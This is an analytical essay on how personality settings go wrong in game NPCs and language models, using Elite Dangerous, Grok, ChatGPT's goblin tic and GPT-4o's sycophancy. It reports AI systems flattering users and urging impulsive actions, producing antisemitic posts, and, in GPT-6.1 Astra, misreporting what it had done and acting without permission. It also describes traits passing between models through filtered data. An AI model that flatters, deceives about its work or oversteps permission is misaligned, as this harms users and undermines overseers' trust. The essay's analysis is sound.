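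A more useful check would have compared the weapon's name with the name of the weapon the block was for. The program had found valid data that belonged somewhere else, as happened with the "Is Classical" condition in *Civilization VI* but not with a misspelled name. One programmer in the thread wrote that such faults are why programmers usually prefer a crash to a program that somehow keeps running.

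Players' own weapons never had the fault, although they use the same data and rules. As Allen pointed out, players can't move out of range of themselves, so each player's machine always controls that player's ship and there is no handover.

Javert, a volunteer moderator, reasoned in the same thread that the fault shouldn't appear in solo play either, because there is no second machine to take over an NPC. One player who had only played solo said he had never seen it. This would also explain why some players insisted nothing was wrong while others posted videos of the weapons.

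It may partly explain why nobody caught the fault in the public test before release. One tester had spent most of his time in solo play or a private group, and had mainly tried missions. But another had fought many NPCs in the mode open to everyone and hadn't noticed any cheating, so the fault may have entered the program late, though Allen didn't say.

### What the pilots decided

This was an execution fault. The settings for the railgun and the slugshot were both correct, but the running program combined them wrongly. Nobody had set a pilot's aggression too high or written a goal such as "find a better weapon".

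The pilots didn't choose their ordinary equipment either. The release notes describe an automatic system that equips each NPC by type, rank and ship. The hybrid weapons appeared later, during a handover between two machines, when the pilot had no decision to make. The fault slightly changed when the pilots fired, because a railgun with a slugshot's data follows the slugshot's firing rules, but it had no known effect on whom they attacked.

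One player in the bug thread encountered the fault on a friendly police ship. He followed it and collected the bounties while it "dispensed hot plasma justice". A helpful policeman would be unlikely to have such a weapon if the pilots had armed themselves to hunt players, but a random mix-up of data could affect police as easily as pirates.

Most players saw only the pirates, just after an update had made NPCs better at fighting, so it was natural to attribute the pirates' skill and weapons to one cause. People who use a language model can make the same mistake when a fault in the software that runs it looks like a change in its persona.

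### From "allowed" to "hunts"

Zac Antonaci, Frontier's head of community management, had announced the cause in the company's *NPC AI update* shortly before Allen explained it. He wrote that the attacks appeared to come from "some form of networking issue" and that it had "allowed the NPC AI to merge weapon stats and abilities". That wording presents the merging as something the AI did once the fault allowed it. Antonaci also joked that the team didn't think the AI had become sentient "in a Skynet-style uprising", a reference to the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

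The articles repeated the joke but left out much of the caution. Gamasutra's *Frontier inadvertently drives Elite* (2016) still held the studio responsible for accidentally driving the AI to create superweapons. Kotaku UK's *Elite's AI Created Super Weapons and Started Hunting Players. Skynet is Here* (2016) held the AI responsible in its headline, although the article quoted Antonaci's sentence about networking. UploadVR's *Elite's New AI is So Clever it Built Weapons that Shouldn't Exist* (2016) attributed the weapons to the AI's intelligence. Futurism's *Is Skynet Real?* also gave the AI a motive, with thephrase "found an opportunity to create super-weapons for itself".

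Several of these articles also reported that the AI could use the new crafting system, in which players spend materials on modifications. This may come from a misreading of the release notes, which list "NPC ships can use modified modules" under the heading "Crafting". Using a modified weapon doesn't require the ability to make one. PC Gamer's *Elite Dangerous patch stops AI developing WMDs* correctly stated that the pilots weren't crafting from recipes, but then described the AI as "building entirely new WMDs".

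Better information was available when Kotaku UK published its article on 3 June, two days after Allen's post. Massively OP's *Elite* (2016) pointed readers to a technical breakdown and explained that the modifications had fetched incorrect data for the weapons. Its only error was to describe the checks as missing. Allen had said that the checks were there and the data passed them.

### The pilots really did attack more often

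The word "hunting" had some basis. In *Elite Dangerous*, a pilot can "interdict" another ship, which means pulling it out of fast travel and into a fight. Eurogamer reported that NPCs did this much more often after the update, even to players with no bounty on them and no valuable cargo.

At least some of this was deliberate, though the designers may not have wanted quite so many attacks. In the change log for the public test, Frontier listed lower minimum cargo and bounty values for a hunter to appear, and a higher chance of meeting pilots who chase the player. This fits a complaint in the bug thread from a player whom NPCs kept attacking over a bounty of just 1,600 credits.

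From the start, Frontier used separate forum threads for the two problems, one for reports of faulty weapons and another for unexpected attacks. A contributor to the players' thread also wanted them kept separate, because he feared that Frontier would respond to the outcry by making the pilots stupid again without fixing the weapons. Antonaci assured players that the AI had "in no way been reduced".

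Brett C, in *Elite Dangerous*, the notes for the patch of 3 June, lists four changes to NPCs:

| Change | What it affects |
| --- | --- |
| NPCs no longer end up with hybrid weapons | the execution fault |
| NPCs who attack only opposing powers leave a player alone if both serve the same superpower | the decision to attack |
| Slightly fewer high-ranking NPCs in general | difficulty |
| Fewer high-ranking NPCs in missions | difficulty |

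Only the second change concerns a pilot's decision to attack. Players and NPCs can each serve a political power, and several powers can belong to one superpower. The old rule apparently treated two powers within the same superpower as opponents. That would be a specification error, though a fault elsewhere in the program could have had the same result. PC Gamer printed all four changes as "the fix" for the superweapons, so a reader could easily conclude that the pilots had been too violent and that Frontier had corrected this.

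Frontier also refunded the insurance costs of everyone who had lost a ship between the update and the patch. Players didn't have to show whether a hybrid weapon or an ordinary pirate had destroyed their ships, which in many cases they couldn't have known.

The next update changed the pilots' behaviour much more. Michael Brookes, the game director, announced that the program would now base the rank of an interdicting NPC on the player's combat rank instead of the player's highest rank in anything. Under the old rule, a trader with rank 7 in trade and rank 2 in combat would face pilots suited to rank 7. The new rule starts from 2 and adds 1 because the trade rank is higher, which gives 3. The old rule, which no headline mentioned, may have done as much as the hybrid weapons to make the galaxy feel hostile to peaceful players.

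### How the case entered the records

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, October 2016) listed the case in a timeline of AI failures as "Game NPCs designed unauthorized superweapons", citing only Kotaku UK. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker warned that most failures reported in the media turn out to have other causes on closer examination, and said they had limited the list to "failures of intended intelligence". By that standard the case doesn't belong there, since the pilots' decision-making didn't produce the weapons.

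The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists the episode as Incident 38. The record's title, *Game AI System Produces Imbalanced Game*, is fairly neutral, but the description refers to an AI system that "went rogue" and began to create weapons. One of the database's classification schemes labels the problem "Specification", which it defines as behaviour that doesn't match the designer's true intentions, a definition that almost any bug meets. The scheme's other two labels are for systems that fail because of their environment or inputs and for systems that people can't adequately monitor or control, but neither describes a misdirected pointer very well.

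A program also classified the incident under a second scheme, listing the AI as the main cause and the result as unintentional. The record is based on 11 press reports, three of which are later articles about AI failures or risks in general. Allen's post isn't among the 11, so a reader has to follow the reference in Massively OP's report to learn what went wrong.

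## Personality traits written into a language model's prompt

We may learn little about language models from the failures in games, because a trait in a game works differently from a trait in a prompt. An aggression of 50 in *Oblivion* is a value on a defined scale, and the rule for starting fights uses it in a fixed way. The word "bold" in a system prompt has no scale and no such rule. It also brings associations from the text the model learned from, in which bold people do things as different as starting companies, insulting their bosses and invading countries. If a developer tells a model to play the invented leader as "a bold scholar", the leader may pursue risky research, attack her neighbour or just talk more dramatically, and the developer can't find out which by reading a file.

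This difference rules out some failures. Changing "peaceful" to "extremely peaceful" can't make a number wrap around and produce a warlike character, although a program that stores traits as numbers and then turns them into words could still make that mistake before the model reads the prompt. A model will also usually understand a misspelling such as "agressive", whereas *Civilization VI* ignored "YEILD". Other failures can still happen with prompts, because they require only that several influences affect one decision or that some software sits between the designer and the character, and both are true of prompts.

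| Failure in a game | Possible counterpart in a prompt |
| --- | --- |
| One priority outweighs the rest, like the science value of 150 | One instruction colours every reply, including those where it doesn't belong |
| Two traits conflict, like Gandhi's two agendas | "Blunt" and "supportive" call for different replies to the same bad essay |
| A trait combines badly with a goal, as with *Oblivion*'s food thieves | An agent told to be persistent and to get a refund writes to the same clerk 40 times |
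| A setting never reaches the program, like "YEILD" | The software sends an old prompt or leaves the persona out |

### Nine levels of a trait

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, tried to put trait words on a scale. They used the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe people: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative feelings). They collected 104 adjectives that mark the low or high end of a trait, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, and added qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely" to create nine levels for each trait.

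Each prompt described a person with one of five traits set at one of nine levels, along with one of 50 short biographies, which made 2,250 simulated people per model. The model then rated statements from a 300-item personality test on a scale from 1 to 5. In 11 of the 12 models tested this way, the scores followed the prompted levels closely, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.80, where 1 means that the scores and the levels put everyone in the same order.

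The size of the effect varied much more between models. Going from the lowest level to the highest moved the typical score by 3.67 points out of a possible 4 in Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model, but by only 0.78 in the much smaller Mistral 7B Instruct. Trait words can therefore adjust a personality by degrees, but how far they move it depends on the model, so a developer who switches models may have to tune the persona again.

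Setting all five traits at once was harder than setting one. When the prompt set only agreeableness, Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness score ranged from 2.37 to 4.12. When the prompt also set the other four traits to extremes, the score ranged only from 2.88 to 3.52, a little over a third of the earlier range. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o kept a range of at least 2.5 points on average with all five set. All these models are now old, and larger ones generally did better, so the range probably shrinks less in current models.

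The associations showed up when the largest models wrote social media posts as these simulated people. A separate program rated the personality in each post, and its ratings mostly agreed with the prompted levels. But some posts by people with extremely low openness expressed conservative political views. The markers for low openness include "uncreative" and "uninquisitive", which aren't political terms. Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that the training data links low openness with conservative views. In a game, lowering a leader's interest in science doesn't change his religion unless someone has written a rule connecting them.

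### Self-description and behaviour

Social media posts show only how a model writes, but an agent's persona also has to affect what it does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personas and compared their questionnaire answers with their behaviour in two tasks.

The first persona was agreeable. The researchers gave the model a moral dilemma, then repeated it with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answer. The second persona had strong self-control. In a card game where good cards earned points and bad ones lost them, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over.

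Han and colleagues then calculated how well each measure predicted whether a model had been given the persona. A coefficient of 0 means the measure doesn't help predict this.

| Persona | Coefficient for the questionnaire | Coefficient for behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-controlled | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 |

The ranges cover three wordings of the persona. A model told to be agreeable reliably described itself as agreeable, but it gave in to the user hardly more often than it did without the instruction. A similar fault in *Civilization* would be an aggression setting that changed how a leader greeted the player but had little effect on how often he went to war.

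The personas also affected traits that the prompts didn't mention. Telling models to have self-control lowered their self-reported agreeableness and openness, and their self-reported conscientiousness was an even better indicator of the persona than their self-reported self-control.

Two tasks are limited evidence, and an agreeable person may still hold firm on a moral dilemma. Model size may also matter. In a separate test without special personas, Han and colleagues checked whether the links between self-description and behaviour ran in the same direction as in studies of people. The links did so about half the time for the smaller models, as expected by chance, but 82% of the time for the largest Qwen model. None of the models was the kind that reasons at length before answering, though many agents now do.

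Questionnaire scores can reflect a tendency to agree as well as personality. A good personality test therefore includes statements that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", so that somebody who agrees with everything doesn't come out as neurotic. If a model gives both kinds of statement an average of 4 out of 5, its neuroticism score is 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3, the middle of the scale, and its tendency to agree is (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = 1 point.

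In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) found that the tendency to answer towards one end of the scale accounted for 81–90% of the variation between the 56 models they tested, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number for every statement. The tendency was weaker in more capable models but didn't disappear.

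This weakens the claim that one model is naturally more neurotic than another. It matters less for the experiment with nine levels, which used the same test, because between 40% and 60% of the statements for each trait are reversed. A model that switched from answering 1 to everything to answering 5 to everything would change its score by at most 0.8 points, so the 3.67-point change in Flan-PaLM 540B's score must come mostly from the content of the statements. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) also found some stable differences between models across repeated tests, though they varied with the language of the test.

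### Cooperators and exploiters

Repeated games measure actions directly. The usual one is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

*NetworkGames* (2025) gave a small model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, 16 personality types and had every type play every other in ten runs of 20 rounds. The "feeling" types cooperated significantly more, and kept cooperating even when some of the "thinking" types exploited them. Here, unlike in the moral dilemmas, the persona clearly changed what the agents did. One reason may be that a description of a warm, caring person fairly directly suggests the option called "cooperate", while "agreeable" doesn't imply a particular view on a moral question.

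Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness when they adjusted a model's internal activity directly instead of describing a persona in the prompt, in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*. Higher agreeableness and conscientiousness made the agents cooperate more but also made them easier to exploit. A developer who tested such an agent only against other cooperative agents would miss the problem, just as Bethesda could miss Ontus Vanin's grudge by testing with a junior mage.

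Some researchers combine numbers with words. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), each agent gets a value between −1 and 1 for agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism. A language model turns these values into a personality description, which becomes the agent's system prompt. This makes the scale explicit, but a model has to interpret the numbers to write the description, and the agent has to interpret the description to make decisions. An agreeableness of 0.5 therefore won't necessarily have half the effect of 1.

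Even when a trait word changes behaviour, it may change the wrong part of it. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) compares people with agents run by Gemini 2.0 Flash in a game where players move around and choose whether to cooperate. Neurotic people tended to switch strategies often, whereas neurotic agents switched slightly less than others and moved away from the other players. Both are reasonable ways for a nervous player to behave. A game designer writing the rule would have had to choose one, but the prompt left the choice to the model.

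Models can also respond differently to the same disposition. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) reports that Willis and colleagues gave agents aggressive, cooperative or neutral dispositions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o favoured aggressive agents more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but the two models gave similar results for cooperative and neutral agents.

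### A pacifist on the war council

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of extreme personas in a war game, though the models it used are now several generations old. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played advisers to the US president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams facing the same crisis. The models chose many of the same actions as the experts, but describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results.

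The models might still have responded to the word "pacifist" in their own system prompts. One model wrote the lines for all six members of a team, and the researchers measured what the team recommended. They describe the simulated discussions as having a "farcical harmony", so the personalities may have disappeared in the general agreement. Telling a single agent that it is a pacifist and asking it to decide alone would be a fairer test of the word's effect.

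Other war games gave each country its own agent. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early one in which eight "nation agents", with different identities and histories, chose from 27 actions over a simulated 14-day crisis. All five models were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes 90 simulations with roles such as "revisionist" and "status-quo" states. It compares models and regions of the world, so it can't isolate the effect of a role. That would require running the same crisis twice and changing only the role.

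### Turning a persona into weights

Two studies connect prompts to game parameters directly by having a language model set the parameters. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, built a game of world conquest similar to *Risk*. Before each match, the model reads a persona and gives weights from 0 to 100, with a default of 5, to rules such as "attack the player who owns the most regions". The program then uses these weights to score every possible move and picks one at random, with higher-scoring moves proportionally more likely. The model plays no further part, so a persona can affect the match only through these weights.

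Licato and colleagues tried two ways of getting the weights. In the direct method, they asked the model for the weights. In the other, the model filled in a questionnaire as the persona would, rating statements such as "I deserve special treatment", and a fixed table converted the answers into weights. Fifty personas played 1,225 matches in each run.

With the questionnaire, GPT-4o's personas tended to play better if they sounded like strategic thinkers, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.40 in two runs. With the direct method, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.05. In one questionnaire run, a geopolitical strategist came first and a small child laughing at a street performer came last, but a person with a fear of throwing things away finished fifth.

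The questionnaire probably helped because people had decided in advance what each answer should mean in the game, whereas a trait word has no fixed place in a rule. If so, some of the improvement came from the table of those meanings and not from the model. Llama 4 did about as well as GPT-4o with the questionnaire, but the correlations were weaker for two smaller models, Mistral Small and Llama 3, which also weighted pairs of opposite rules less consistently.

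The conversion may also have a scaling problem. Under the published formula, the weight of a persona's favorite rule can rise to 0.5 × 95 + 5 = 52.5, but the weight of its least favorite only falls to 5 − 0.5/5 = 4.9. A persona could then have strong preferences but hardly any aversions. The division by 5 may be a misprint, since multiplying by 5 would give a more sensible 2.5.

### A language model sets Gandhi's kind of numbers

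The other study, *Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), uses *Civilization V* itself, with the Vox Populi mod. A language model acts as the strategist for one of four players. After every turn it reads a report on the game and can choose a strategy, a technology or a policy. It can also change the leader's persona, a list of 26 numbers. In the published example, Casimir III of Poland has a Boldness of 5, a WarBias of 2, a Loyalty of 8 and a Forgiveness of 1.

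The game's ordinary program moves the armies and conducts diplomacy. The language model can't declare war. Like a game designer, it can only change numbers that make war more or less likely. The turn report describes what each strategy does but lists the persona values without a range or explanation. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not match the model's plans, for instance if the program declares war before the army is ready.

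A comparison of two language models with the game's own strategist, an ordinary program, covered 2,327 complete games. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B played 983, GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company z.ai, played 425, and the program played the rest. Their win rates did not differ significantly, but they played very differently. After adjusting for which civilization each played, the share of turns spent aiming for conquest was about 44 percentage points higher for GPT-OSS-120B than for the program, and about 12 points higher for GLM-4.6.

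Nobody had told either model to be warlike. The system prompt described each one as an expert player and listed all the ways to win. In a game, a missing trait gets a default value that somebody chose and that a modder can look up. A model with no persona in its prompt also has defaults, but the developer has to find them by watching it play. These defaults matter in this kind of game because every investment in one area takes production away from the others, as *SAGA* (2026) points out in describing agents for the open-source game FreeCiv. A leader who prepares for conquest has less production left for science and culture.

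The prompt included instructions not to "shy away from pivoting strategies" and to "avoid wishful thinking". Even so, GPT-OSS-120B changed strategy 34 times per 100 turns and GLM-4.6 14 times, compared with 52 for the ordinary program. Chen and colleagues also saw losing models sometimes choose "WinningWars", a strategy for finishing off a beaten enemy, which hastened the models' defeat. Unlike the misspelled settings in *Civilization VI*, these instructions reached the model, but they didn't produce the intended behaviour. They may still have helped a little, and running the same games without them would show whether they did.

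GLM-4.6 changed its persona more often, at 6.3 times per 100 turns, or about 24 times in a game of average length. This could make a leader more responsive, but perhaps too changeable for the kind of diplomacy Soren Johnson described.

### Grok and the retired instructions

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted some of the posts, took the chatbot offline for a time and apologised four days later.

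In its apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI said the cause was an update to a "code path upstream" of the chatbot and was unrelated to the underlying language model. According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and was active for 16 hours. It added "a set of deprecated instructions", meaning ones the company had retired. Dataconomy reports that the instructions xAI blamed included "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post".

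Neither line mentions Hitler, and either might suit a chatbot meant to be lively. The trouble comes from the surrounding posts. In a thread full of extremist remarks, the second line is an instruction to match their tone, and the first discourages the model from softening the result. The same two lines would probably be harmless in a thread about gardening. Low responsibility in *Oblivion* works in much the same way, since a character with that setting steals only when hungry and near someone else's food.

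If xAI's account is right, two things went wrong. First, the software sent the model retired instructions. This execution fault resembles the one in *Elite Dangerous*, where the program found valid data that belonged to another weapon. Second, the instructions themselves were a specification error, assuming whoever wrote them wanted frank and engaging replies and not hateful ones.

xAI said it had found the responsible lines through ablations, which means removing one suspected cause at a time and checking whether the behaviour stops. It didn't say how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line. Those numbers would matter because the lines may have worked together. Suppose Grok gives 20 hateful replies in 100 tests with both lines, and 2 with either one alone. Removing either line then looks like a cure, and it would be misleading to call just one of them the cause.

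Musk's explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The historian Angus Johnston said this was easy to disprove, because in one of the most widely shared exchanges Grok had introduced the antisemitism with no bigoted posts before it in the thread. His example also counts against blaming the instruction about tone, since there was no hateful tone to reflect, but it doesn't rule out the other retired instructions. Musk had also said that he wanted a less "politically correct" chatbot, and on 4 July he announced that the company had improved Grok significantly. Outsiders can't tell how much those earlier changes contributed.

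The claim that the fault was independent of the language model may be true of the change that triggered the behaviour, but how a model responds to "tell it like it is" depends on its training, and another model might only have become rude. Hall, an expert quoted in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), regards such problems as chronic in chatbots that rely on machine learning.

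This was the second time in three months that xAI had blamed the text its software gave to Grok. In May, Grok had repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. xAI then published the prompt. Outsiders can check the published wording, but they would need a log of the exact text sent with each request to see whether the software adds anything else before the model reads it.

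Within days of the apology, the name "MechaHitler" came back in Grok 4, xAI's new model, for a different reason. According to xAI's explanation of 15 July, quoted by Willison (2025), the model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and used that. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from the model's "independent analysis". Deleting the retired instructions wouldn't have stopped these searches, because the model would still have had no surname and the meme would still have been online.

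## Personality traits trained into a language model

After xAI traced Grok's outburst to retired instructions, it could delete them. A developer can't remove a trained trait this way, and the trait may spread beyond where the developer wanted it. OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT helped spread a habit of mentioning goblins to several models, including one that never offered the personality.

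### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI first checked for the habit after it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company looked for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". By that definition, mentioning goblins is probably a tic when a model does it repeatedly in answers about tax returns, but not when the answer is about fantasy novels.

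A safety researcher who had seen ChatGPT use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be added to the list. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Some users complained that "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. This time OpenAI noticed that the word was especially common among users who had selected the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The Nerdy system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and included an instruction to undercut pretension with playful language.

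Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses shows how concentrated the habit was:

| Group | Share of mentions | Share of responses | Mentions relative to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nerdy | 66.7% | 2.5% | 26.7 |
| Everything else | 33.3% | 97.5% | 0.34 |

On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as any other response.

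The prompt explains part of this, since a goblin is a playful image. But mentions were also rising from one model to the next, which made OpenAI suspect the training. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning, which trains a model with reward signals. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

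This percentage counts datasets and doesn't measure the size of the advantage. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the word. Answers that mention goblins may be more playful throughout, in which case the reward was partly working as intended. One could test this by changing only "goblin" to "glitch" in each answer and scoring the answers again. If the scores fell, the word itself had been raising them. OpenAI reports no such test and doesn't explain why the reward favoured the creatures.

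### Goblins without the persona

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions increased in samples with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

A habit can look confined to one personality even when it has increased by the same factor in all of a model's answers. Suppose 8 in 100 Nerdy answers mention a goblin, compared with 1 in 1,000 other answers. If both rates triple, to 24 in 100 and 3 in 1,000, Nerdy answers still mention goblins 80 times as often. Someone who looked only at how concentrated the mentions were in Nerdy answers would blame that personality and miss the threefold increase in the other answers.

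OpenAI thinks a feedback loop made the problem worse. Rewards for a playful style also reinforced mentions of goblins in some playful answers, so the model mentioned them more often. OpenAI then reused the model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example replies. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

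The parallel increase is good evidence that the habit spread from one setting to the other during training. The evidence that the fine-tuning data helped pass it on is weaker. The goblins in that data could have contributed, but their presence doesn't show how much. OpenAI could measure their effect by training one copy of a model on the full data and another on the same data without the creature examples.

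### Did the Nerdy reward start it?

The earliest goblins probably did not come from the Nerdy reward, which strengthened an existing habit. Gizmodo reported in April 2026 that some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year, and OpenAI accepts that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in April 2025, described a choice of several default personalities as something still planned. An earlier source also fits how reinforcement learning works, because a reward can only favour goblins if the model already writes about them sometimes.

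A stronger objection came from *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post written the day after a user drew attention to OpenAI's instruction against goblins. The post described a small experiment that put short questions to five GPT models, ten times each. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times. Asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the five models mentioned goblins in only 2 of 50 answers. The post treated this as evidence against the idea that the goblins were a side effect of training, since a side effect should have shown up in such answers. It slightly favoured the explanation that coding personas sometimes bring out a weak state in the models.

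But the experiment asked for one-word answers, which have no room for the metaphors in which OpenAI says the habit appears. The sample was also small. If one ordinary answer in 200 contained a goblin, 50 answers would contain none about 78% of the time. One person who replied to the post had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour and told it that he liked its goblins, and they then appeared in every other turn. The experiment is good evidence that the models weren't obsessed with goblins in every setting, but OpenAI's figures don't suggest that they were.

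The post also lists early guesses about the cause. One was that a couple of the people who rate answers for training loved goblin imagery and that training exaggerated their preference. This would explain why a reward favoured the word, but nobody has published the ratings that would confirm it.

### Getting the goblins out

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Retiring it would have reduced total mentions by only about two-thirds if every Nerdy user had switched to another personality and the other personalities' rates had stayed the same.

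OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. So OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt. The Decoder quotes the instruction, which bans goblins, pigeons and all other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction.

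OpenAI's published measurements end with GPT-5.5. They don't cover a model trained from the start without the goblin reward, which would be the best test of the fix.

Filtering out words that express a trait may not stop a model from learning it from training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain sequence, then trained a "student" copy of the same original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal had no such effect.

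Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and the teacher takes a small training step. If the student then takes a small enough step towards imitating any of the teacher's outputs, even ones unrelated to the trait, it will also move towards the teacher, barring a rare exception. In the experiments, the effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting points.

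A goblin habit could in principle survive a word filter in the same way, since a developer may reuse one model's answers to train a close relative. The effect should be weaker for OpenAI, because a commercial model learns from a huge mixture of sources, while the student model learned only from a teacher deliberately given a strong preference. Preferences for some animals also failed to pass from teacher to student in the open models that Cloud and colleagues tried, and they don't know why.

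### Too much applause for GPT-4o

A year before the goblin report, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, accidentally gave it a much less appealing personality. The update reached all users on 25 April 2025. The model flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

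OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

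For example, suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can write a candid reply or a flattering one. The candid reply scores 8 points on the primary signal, and the flattering one scores 5. On users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the developers count at half weight, the candid reply scores 4 and the flattering one 9. A second change, perhaps to memory, happens to add 1 point to flattering replies.

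| Training setup | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary signal only | 8 | 5 |
| With thumbs at half weight | 10 | 9.5 |
| With the second change only | 8 | 6 |
| With both changes | 10 | 10.5 |

Training still favours candour with either change alone, so each looks safe, but the two together make it favour flattery even though the primary signal is unchanged. OpenAI usually tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them. It also evaluated the combined model before launch, but those tests did not detect the problem.

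One reason may be that a test used the same kind of evidence as the training. Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage. If flattery earns a thumbs-up, training makes the model flatter more, and the flattery then appears as an improvement in the test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because the trial users seemed happy.

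This was a specification error, since the combined rewards favoured behaviour that OpenAI's published rules discourage. It resembles the science value of 150 in *Civilization VI*, where one priority became strong enough to outweigh the others. The *Civilization* players could change that number and rerun the match. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so how much each change contributed is unknown. The first of the two accounts also describes the thumbs signal as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second describes it as an addition in this update. Both could be true if the company had previously used the signal in some other way.

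*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, faults OpenAI for never promising to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI promised instead to test for sycophancy and to let problems of personality, reliability or deception block a launch even when metrics looked good. In September 2026, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become less honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, citing the Wall Street Journal). So behaviour can now stop a launch at OpenAI, at least when it is deceptive or unauthorised.

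### The price of warmth

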